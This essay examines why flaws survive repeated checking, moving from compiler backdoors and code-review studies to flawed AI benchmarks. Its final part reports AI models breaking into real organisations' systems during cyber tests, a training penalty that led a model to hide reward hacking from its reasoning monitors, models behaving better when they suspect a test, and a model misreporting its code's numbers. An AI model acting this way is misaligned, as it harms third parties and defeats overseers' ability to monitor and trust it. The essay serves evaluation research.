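Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could add a back door that no review of source code would find. He first changed a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change that caused the compiler to insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling the altered source once, he could restore the original.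 The source code of both programs was then clean, but every later version of the compiler would still add the secret password. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself, a standard by which nobody can trust any computer, and noted that someone could hide a similar trick in the processor. He showed that such an attack is possible, but did not show that it is common. David Wheeler later developed a way to detect it. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, uses the result to compile that source again, and compares the final program with the suspect compiler. This works if the independent compiler doesn't contain the same back door.

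A compiler can also remove a safeguard without anyone intending harm. Yang and colleagues mention this happening to a security check in Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code. A routine reorganisation of the code introduced an operation into the check whose result the C standard leaves undefined, and the compiler turned the check into an instruction that does nothing. The running program no longer performed the check, although a reviewer could still read it in the source code.

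### Do flaws gather at the boundaries?

Ariane 5, the Therac-25 and Heartbleed are famous because they went wrong. Engineers reuse components successfully all the time, but those successes don't prompt inquiries. These cases therefore show how misplaced trust can cause a disaster, but not how often trust is misplaced. Not all of them involve a boundary between components, either. Heartbleed was an ordinary mistake, a missing length check that anyone looking for one could have seen within a single function.

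The studies of proved systems are better evidence because they covered both the proved and the unproved parts. If a proof removes the flaws from the middle of a system, any that remain must be elsewhere, so the more informative result is where they were among the unproved parts. Fonseca and colleagues found them in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically make up a few hundred lines, and not in the operating system or the core of the proving software. But they concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed flaws elsewhere. Leveson and Turner give some independent support. They regard the Therac-25 as unusual because it involved coding errors, and write that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that leave something out or mishandle conditions in the system's surroundings.

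There is firmer evidence that examination improves the parts it reaches. Besides CompCert's results, Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three systems with proofs, but counted 12 in one year of reports on four comparable systems without them. They warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs were much larger and had far more users. In OpenSSL, the average severity of reported vulnerabilities fell from 5.6 out of 10 before Heartbleed to 4.2 in 2017–2019, and their number dropped back to about seven a year. By then the project required reviews of every change and had more than tripled its unit tests. The number may have dropped partly because fewer people were searching.

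The boundary code is small, so checking it separately can take little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the connecting code, specifications and tools. These tests detected 13 of the 16 flaws without retesting the proved parts. But they already knew about the flaws when they wrote the tests, so this doesn't show how many unknown flaws the tests would find.

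## What do human reviewers miss, and does repetition make them worse?

Reviewing a component helps only if the reviewer notices its flaws. There is little record of who read the code that contained the decades-old flaws, so the best evidence comes from recent reviews, for which software keeps a full log, and from experiments in which researchers planted flaws in code and counted how many reviewers found them.

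### Flaws caught and flaws missed

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compares reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that let one through, all from the open-source operating system Chromium OS. The study uses a case-control design. In medicine, where this design is common, researchers take people with and without a disease and look back for differences between them.

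The researchers searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, then read the promising ones and identified 516 that had caught a security flaw. To find reviews that had missed one, they traced 239 security flaws that developers had fixed later to 374 changes that reviewers had approved. The two groups contained very different kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Caught | Missed |
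|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous operations | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a size | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Wrong conversion between data types | 1 | 16 |

Reviewers mostly caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, and missed those they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of the program. Heartbleed occurred because OpenSSL didn't check its input and relied on a length stated by the other computer. An error in converting between data types destroyed Ariane 5.

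Paul and colleagues collected the two groups in different ways, so these numbers are not detection rates. Their search words included "race", "deadlock" and the names of several dangerous functions, which made comments about those flaws easy to find. If reviewers missed a dangerous function and it caused an overflow, the team would probably have classed the flaw as an overflow. But the team also searched for "permission" and "privilege", and still found few reviews that had caught faulty access control.

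They then built a statistical model of what distinguished the two groups. Given one review of each kind, the model correctly identified the one that caught its flaw about 91% of the time. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders of files) that a change affected. Each additional directory lowered by about a quarter the odds of catching the flaw (the number caught divided by the number missed), so the odds for a change across five directories are about a third of those for a change within one. Flaws in changes meant to fix a bug had 4.55 times the odds of being caught, perhaps because reviewers read such changes more warily. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

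Experiments avoid the problem of collecting the two groups, because the researchers know where the flaws are. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers may differ in how readily they call something a flaw as well as in how well they spot one.

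### The end of the list

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list matters. They asked 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers, to review a change to five short files, without telling them that it contained two flaws. One flaw was in the first file and the other in the last, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half the participants.

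One of the flaws resembled the missing century rule in isLeapYear. Customers at levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. This flaw was found by 34 of 56 participants (61%) when its file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other flaw, a missing "break" instruction, was found by 26 of 50 (52%) when its file came first and by 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

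Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. They may have become less attentive, or just wanted to finish. Nearly three-quarters thought the position of the discount flaw had not affected whether they found it.

The effect looks much smaller in the history of real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes to 182 projects and counted a file as flawed if the next change to it was a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were flawed, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. The measure is crude, since reviewers probably did not miss a flaw in more than half of all files. The difference may also not be due to position alone, because only large changes have a thirtieth file and alphabetical order may put different kinds of file in different places. The number of files in a change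 had a clearer effect on reviewers' comments. Each additional file lowered the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%, so a file in a ten-file change had roughly half the odds of one in a two-file change.

### Not looking or not knowing

A reviewer may miss a flaw because they don't know that this kind of code is dangerous, or because they know but aren't thinking about it. A warning should help only in the second case. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) used this difference to tell the two apart in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*

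Researchers asked 146 participants to review a program for managing employees' holidays. One version contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. After the review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

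| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

Of the 80 people who had missed the flaw, 20 found it after the warning, so they evidently had the knowledge but hadn't applied it. The other 60 still missed it, but not all of them lacked the knowledge. Several who missed the unchecked number said they hadn't paid enough attention, and others had mistaken an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability.

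The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw anyway. However, only 76 of the 146 found the ordinary bug in the first review, and nobody else found it during the second look. This suggests that the warning changed what people were looking for, and that fewer would have found the flaw by rereading alone.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) had a proper comparison group. It randomly assigned 150 participants to one of four sets of instructions before a single review. The code registered website users and had two vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method with well-known weaknesses.

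| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 24% of participants given ordinary instructions found at least one vulnerability, compared with 72% across the three groups told to look for security problems. The chance of finding one was about three times as high, which is a very large effect for a short instruction. Braz and colleagues write that the participants told to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

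The checklists added no significant benefit, even though the shorter one contained only items relevant to the code. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 20 percentage points. Many people who missed MD5 despite having a checklist said they lacked the necessary knowledge. A checklist can remind people to check how the passwords are protected, but it is little help if they think MD5 is a good method.

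In the ordinary group, people who missed the logged password most often said they were concentrating on other things, such as the structure of the code. One participant who missed MD5 wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." The companies that built OpenSSL into their products made much the same assumption.

This kind of inattention could help explain how the flaw in EDK II survived four revisions, if the maintainers were working on something other than security at the time. It is a weaker explanation for OpenBSD, whose developers were looking for security flaws all along.

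In both experiments, volunteers reviewed about 150 lines of unfamiliar code online in return for a five-dollar donation to charity. People who maintain a program for years know it much better and have more reason to care, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to them.

### Habituation, vigilance, rarity and automation

Even reviewers who know what to look for may stop noticing it. At least four effects with different causes can lead to this, and people often call them all fatigue or complacency.

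| Effect | What brings it on | How it might appear in checking software |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The same person meets the same thing repeatedly, without consequence | A developer no longer reads the nightly test report |
| Decline of vigilance | A long period of continuous watching | A reviewer reads the last files of a large change less carefully |
| Prevalence effect | The thing people are looking for is rare | A reviewer who hardly ever sees a vulnerability dismisses a real one |
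| Over-reliance on automation | A machine is already checking | A reviewer skips the memory handling because a fuzzer has tested it |

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) measured habituation to security warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They showed 22 people pictures of computer screens while a scanner measured their brain activity. Twenty of the pictures were security warnings and 20 showed ordinary programs. Each appeared six times, in random order, for three seconds at a time. Another 20 pictures appeared only once, so the researchers could check whether any decline in activity was due to general tiredness.

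Activity in the brain areas that process images fell steadily from the first showing to the sixth, by a similar amount for warnings and ordinary screens. It rose in two areas that other researchers have linked to inattention. An earlier study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found a large drop in activity the second time people saw a warning.

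A weaker brain response doesn't prove that someone ignores a warning, because a familiar picture may simply take less effort to recognise. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also observed people installing apps on their mobile devices over three weeks. The participants heeded privacy warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing appearance. In a separate five-day experiment with a brain scanner, attention partly recovered overnight.

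A nightly report that all tests have passed is quite similar to such a warning, since the same person sees the same message repeatedly and nothing bad happens. An old line of code is less similar, because reviewers mostly read changed lines. If a line was written in 1998 and hasn't changed since, hardly any reviewers may have read it often enough to become habituated to it.

Vigilance declines much faster. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment that imitated radar operators' work. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond when it occasionally took a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

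A code reviewer, unlike a radar operator, can set the pace, go back and take a break. Fregnan and colleagues' result for the last file is the closest parallel in code review, but their participants spent only minutes on each file. A decline within one session also can't by itself explain why a flaw survives for years, because the next reviewer starts fresh. It could if all reviewers read the files in the same order, because they would all be tired when they reached the last ones.

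The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

This can happen even if people see just as well as before. Suppose that each piece of code gives a reviewer some level of suspicion, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for sound code and 2 for flawed code. The reviewer reports anything above a threshold t. If a share p of the pieces are flawed, and a missed flaw is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that leads to the least harm is

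t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/p].

When half the pieces are flawed, the threshold t is 1, and the reviewer catches 84% of the flaws. When 1 in 100 is flawed, t rises to about 3.3, and the reviewer catches only 10%. The higher threshold is sensible if a missed flaw and a false alarm are equally harmful. But if a missed flaw is 99 times as harmful, the best threshold drops back to 1. A reviewer who raises the threshold because flaws are rare, without considering how much damage they can do, will miss far too many.

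Security flaws rarely come up in code review. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 review comments from four projects in the OpenStack and Qt communities and confirmed that 614 of them, about 1 in 700, identified a security flaw. The rate could be low because the code had few security flaws or because reviewers overlooked most of them.

The prevalence effect also makes it harder to apply the results of the experiment with the 146 reviewers to ordinary work. Reviewers who received the warning knew that the code contained a vulnerability, so they had good reason to report anything suspicious. Reviewers in ordinary work never have that certainty, and a general reminder to think about security would probably help them less.

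A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested over-reliance on automation. Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a computer that announced events they had to respond to. The computer was usually right but occasionally failed to announce an event. Students with the computer responded to these missed events 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time, although both groups had the same instruments.

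A reviewer who knows that a program has passed years of fuzzing may look less carefully for memory errors. The same could happen when an AI model has reviewed a change first. In software, however, relying on the tool is often reasonable because it is better than people at finding certain flaws. But reviewers may also rely on it for flaws it can't detect.

None of these four experiments involved code. The participants looked at screens, dials, images or instruments, and what they had to notice was usually obvious once they looked at it. To find the flaw in OpenBSD, a reviewer had to work out how several parts of a program interact. An inattentive reviewer is surely less likely to do that, but we can't estimate how much less likely from these experiments.

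### Reading the same code again

Some evidence from code review suggests that repetition may make people worse. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss a security flaw. They offer "review fatigue" as one explanation. They also suggest that people with many reviews may have less time for each, or that finding security flaws may take special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach.

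In the same data, however, reviewers who had taken part in a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch the flaw. Those who had taken part in all of them had an estimated 1.8 times the odds of catching it compared with those who had taken part in none. Reviewers also did better with authors whose code they had often reviewed, perhaps because they knew what mistakes to expect. In the experiment with the holiday program, people who had reviewed code more often in the past year were more likely to find the vulnerability, but there was no such effect in the later experiment with 150 participants.

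Paul and colleagues did not find that reviewers who knew a file well did worse, which suggests that habituation is not the main result of working with the same code. But they measured how well people judged new changes to a file, and knowing the file naturally helps with that. An expert on a file could be the best person to review its next change and still be the least likely to question old assumptions in code they accepted years before.

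None of these studies followed reviewers who reread the same code over months or years, so the idea that habituation helps flaws survive for decades is inferred from other tasks. To test it directly, researchers could have people reread a file every month for a year, then plant a flaw in it and compare how often they and newcomers find it. The regular readers would know the code better, which could hide the effect, so the newcomers would first need to study notes detailed enough to give them similar knowledge.

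Such an experiment would still show only that habituation can make a reviewer miss a flaw. To show that it did so for any of the four old flaws found in 2026, we would at least need to know whether the same person had reviewed the faulty lines more than once, and the public accounts don't include that information.

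## Have model evaluations carried flaws that repeated runs did not reveal?

Developers rerun evaluations of AI models far more often than anyone rereads old code. They may run a popular benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, on every major new model for years. If one of its expected answers is wrong, every run grades that question against the same wrong answer. Since 2021, people have found flaws of this kind in answer keys, graders and isolated test environments.

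### Errors in the answer key

Some of the best-documented errors are in collections of labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object they show. Researchers train a model on one part of a collection and score its answers against the labels in another part, the test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples where a trained model's predictions suggested that the label was wrong, and people then checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true share is probably higher, since nobody checked the unflagged examples.

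One of the ten was ImageNet, a photograph collection that had been in use for about a decade. Its makers had searched the web for pictures of each category and asked paid workers to confirm that the pictures matched. This is much like a positive test, because a worker asked only whether a picture fits one category may agree even when another fits better. But the errors did little damage to comparisons between models, whose rankings on the benchmarks stayed the same when the researchers removed or corrected the wrong labels.

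MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, came out in 2020, and developers used it to compare nearly every major language model over the next four years. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers reread a sample of the questions and looked up the original sources where they could find them. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions had an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or no correct option. More than half of the virology questions they examined had errors.

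An error rate of this size limits how high a good model can score. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 60 of them. A model that always gives the right answer then scores 94%. Let a be the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of faulty questions where it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

0.94a + 0.06m.

Model A answers 98% of the sound questions correctly and matches the key on 5% of the faulty ones, so it scores 92.4%. Model B answers 96% of the sound questions correctly but matches the key on half of the faulty ones, so it scores 93.2%. B scores higher even though it makes twice as many mistakes on the sound questions. This could happen if B's training data included the published key, or if B had learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the key.

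B overtakes A only if its lead in m is more than 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7, times A's lead in a. If A is 2 percentage points better on the sound questions, B needs a lead of about 31 points on the faulty ones. If A is 7 points better, B needs a lead of about 110 points, which is impossible. Wrong keys can therefore reorder strong models that are close together, but not models that are far apart. Running both models a hundred times would reduce the random variation in their scores, which would make B's undeserved lead look more certain.

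### Graders that reward nothing or reject good work

The company Sierra published τ-bench in June 2024 to test how well AI agents (models that act through software tools) handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains a required piece of text. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

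About a year later, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reported that an agent that stopped immediately scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. Companies had been quoting τ-bench in their announcements. When Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said the model's airline score had risen from 36% to 46%. The older version had therefore scored slightly lower than the agent that stopped immediately.

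Repeated trials make this flaw worse. One of τ-bench's measures, pass^k, is the share of tasks in which an agent succeeds in all k attempts. It is meant to reward reliability. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.6² = 36% with two attempts and 0.6⁸ = 1.7% with eight. The agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38%.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, mostly erred in the other direction. Each task comes from a real problem reported in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the old code and must write a fix. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original programmer's fix and passed after it, along with tests that should pass both before and after. OpenAI knew that many tasks in the original 2023 benchmark were unfair, so it had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699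 of the benchmark's tasks. In August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

For the next eighteen months, developers routinely quoted scores on these 500 tasks when they released models. The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI began to ask whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

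The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the model had no way to determine, such as the name of a particular function. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The 64 attempts helped show the engineers which tasks to examine, but somebody still had to read the tasks to find out whether the model or the test was at fault.

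A model that failed these 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that, for some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description from memory. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the answers.

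The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it probably left out tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes, since models appear to solve those. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it also later audited.

That audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, included two separate reviews. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken, so it withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the previous eight months.

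The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem was that the tests were too lenient. The other 24.7% had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of that 24.7% could score at most 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either it guessed or remembered what some of the tests required, or the engineers called some tasks broken that weren't.

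### Test environments with an open connection

Some evaluations measure how well a model can break into computers. In a common format called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic used such environments, built by another company, Irregular, and told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the environments did have internet access. In several runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations.

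Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how the company found out. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 24, it had found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

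The review relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed some of the runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, so environments with an open connection had been in use for at least roughly six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further incidents of similar severity.

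Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review, or about 1 in 23,500, had led to a break-in. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests could have revealed the error without anyone reading the runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards.

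This case closely resembles that of Ariane 5, whose engineers relied on tests that left out the new rocket's trajectory. The evidence of what the evaluators believed is also unusually good, because they stated their belief in the model's instructions.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the test software and its operation than to misbehaviour by the models. For much of their runs, two of the three models had described the real systems as part of the simulation. In September Anthropic revised this view and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what the models said. It had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded run and changed the evidence the model received. Stronger signs that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.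 Anthropic now blames the incidents partly on biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to the same mistaken conclusion that nothing was real.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning that its models could behave this badly. After the incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Any safety argument that relied on the earlier tests needed the same correction. Other companies had similar problems. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September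 that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks similar but had a different cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI knew the model had internet access, which it had turned on deliberately, as it normally did at the time, but it underestimated what the model would do with that access. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute has since restricted internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

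### A penalty on written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. This works only if models that cheat tend to say so there. In October 2026, Google described how an error in training can make them less likely to do so.

During training, a model receives rewards for good results and may learn to earn them through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can penalise the shortcuts, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which such a penalty had accidentally also been affecting the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

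*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

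If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The runs were small, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

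Like Google, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in some of its training runs. It traced this to several configuration errors. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month to rebuild the software behind them. During that time it found problems of various kinds in more than 10% of the environments.

### Models that suspect a test

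An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way during the test as when people use it. Even a test with a correct answer key, a careful grader and a sealed environment can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and therefore behaves better.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as one of several changes that make models harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Considering this possibility does not mean that the model concluded it was true or acted on it.

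Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for an effect of test awareness on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of the audit records, an automated judge found that awareness of a test had influenced a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

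*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

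To see what this could do to an evaluation, suppose that a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not suspect a test and in 7% when it does, and that it suspects one in 96% of the runs. The evaluation will then measure a cheating rate of

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%.

If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there is 34%. More runs would not bring the 8% closer to 34%. Real cases are less clear-cut, since a model may also suspect a test during real work.

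The incidents at Anthropic show that a model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as a test. Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

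None of the old software flaws behaved differently under test. The faulty code in OpenBSD handled a given sequence of packets the same way whether a tester, an attacker or an ordinary user sent it. Some other software does behave differently. Some race conditions disappear when a tester slows the program down to watch it, because this changes the timing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software, written by its engineers, that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. But a model can learn during training to recognise a test, without being programmed to, and the ability may improve from one version to the next without anyone intending it.

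Models can also learn the answers to a test, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A language model may score higher on a test after its answers are published, unlike a function such as isLeapYear, whose unit test results would not change. A public benchmark can therefore become less informative over time even if nobody changes the questions.

### Which explanations fit?

| Flaw | Time before discovery | What revealed it | Closest explanation |
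|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in ImageNet | About a decade | A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked them | Positive tests |
| Errors in MMLU | About 4 years | People reread a sample of questions | Trusted component |
| τ-bench's credit for doing nothing | About a year | Researchers tried an agent that did nothing | Positive tests |
| Overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified | 18 months | Engineers reread tasks that a model kept failing | Positive tests |
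| Open connection in Anthropic's evaluations | Roughly six months or more | Another company's disclosure prompted a search | Trusted component |
| Penalty on written reasoning at Google | Not published | Google analysed a small training run | Trusted component, but only for the accident itself |
| Answers learned from public benchmarks | Varies by model | OpenAI asked models to recall the answers | None |
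| Models that recognise tests | Varies by model | Evaluators examined models' reasoning and internal activity | None |

Programmers wrote the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified to check a particular fix, so other solutions had to resemble that fix to pass. Such tests confirm what their writers already believe, as does a test that takes its expected answers from the faulty isLeapYear. The explanation for τ-bench is less certain. Its makers may have thought only about agents that try to help, or they may have known about the problem and considered it minor.

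Trust in an unexamined part best explains the open connection. It also explains why so many developers used MMLU without rereading its questions, since each could assume that someone else had checked them. It does not explain the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, because three engineers had examined every task before publication. The later audit used at least six engineers per task and concentrated on tasks that a capable model kept failing. In 2024 no model could have narrowed the search in this way, because even the best ones failed so many sound tasks.

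The accidental penalty at Google was a familiar kind of configuration error, but it had an unfamiliar effect. The model changed in response to the check, so the check altered what it was measuring. None of the three explanations covers this, because they concern the people who do the checking. They don't cover models that remember answers or recognise a test either. AISI's incident would fit only if the expectation that the model would stay within its task counted as a trusted component, which would stretch the term to cover nearly every wrong assumption.

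There is little evidence for habituation. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. Seeing too many warnings could explain these mistakes, but so could overwork, because Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Overworked reviewers make mistakes even with warnings that are new to them.

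peralice describes a similar near miss. When a grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first thought that the grader was faulty, because the model's own account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code. In this case, what nearly hid the problem was trust in the model's account, not the number of warnings.

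### Tests last longer than models

Models are seldom used for as long as the code in OpenBSD. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and had replaced the model with Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks. Tests last longer. MMLU remained a standard benchmark for four years, while models' scores on it rose from barely better than guessing to close to the maximum. For studying long-lived flaws, benchmarks and harnesses are therefore more comparable to old code than models are.

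The open connection at Anthropic is an example. The four known incidents involved different models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, Mythos 5, and a model the company used only for research. But the environments came from the same partner, and all four incidents involved the same kind of error.

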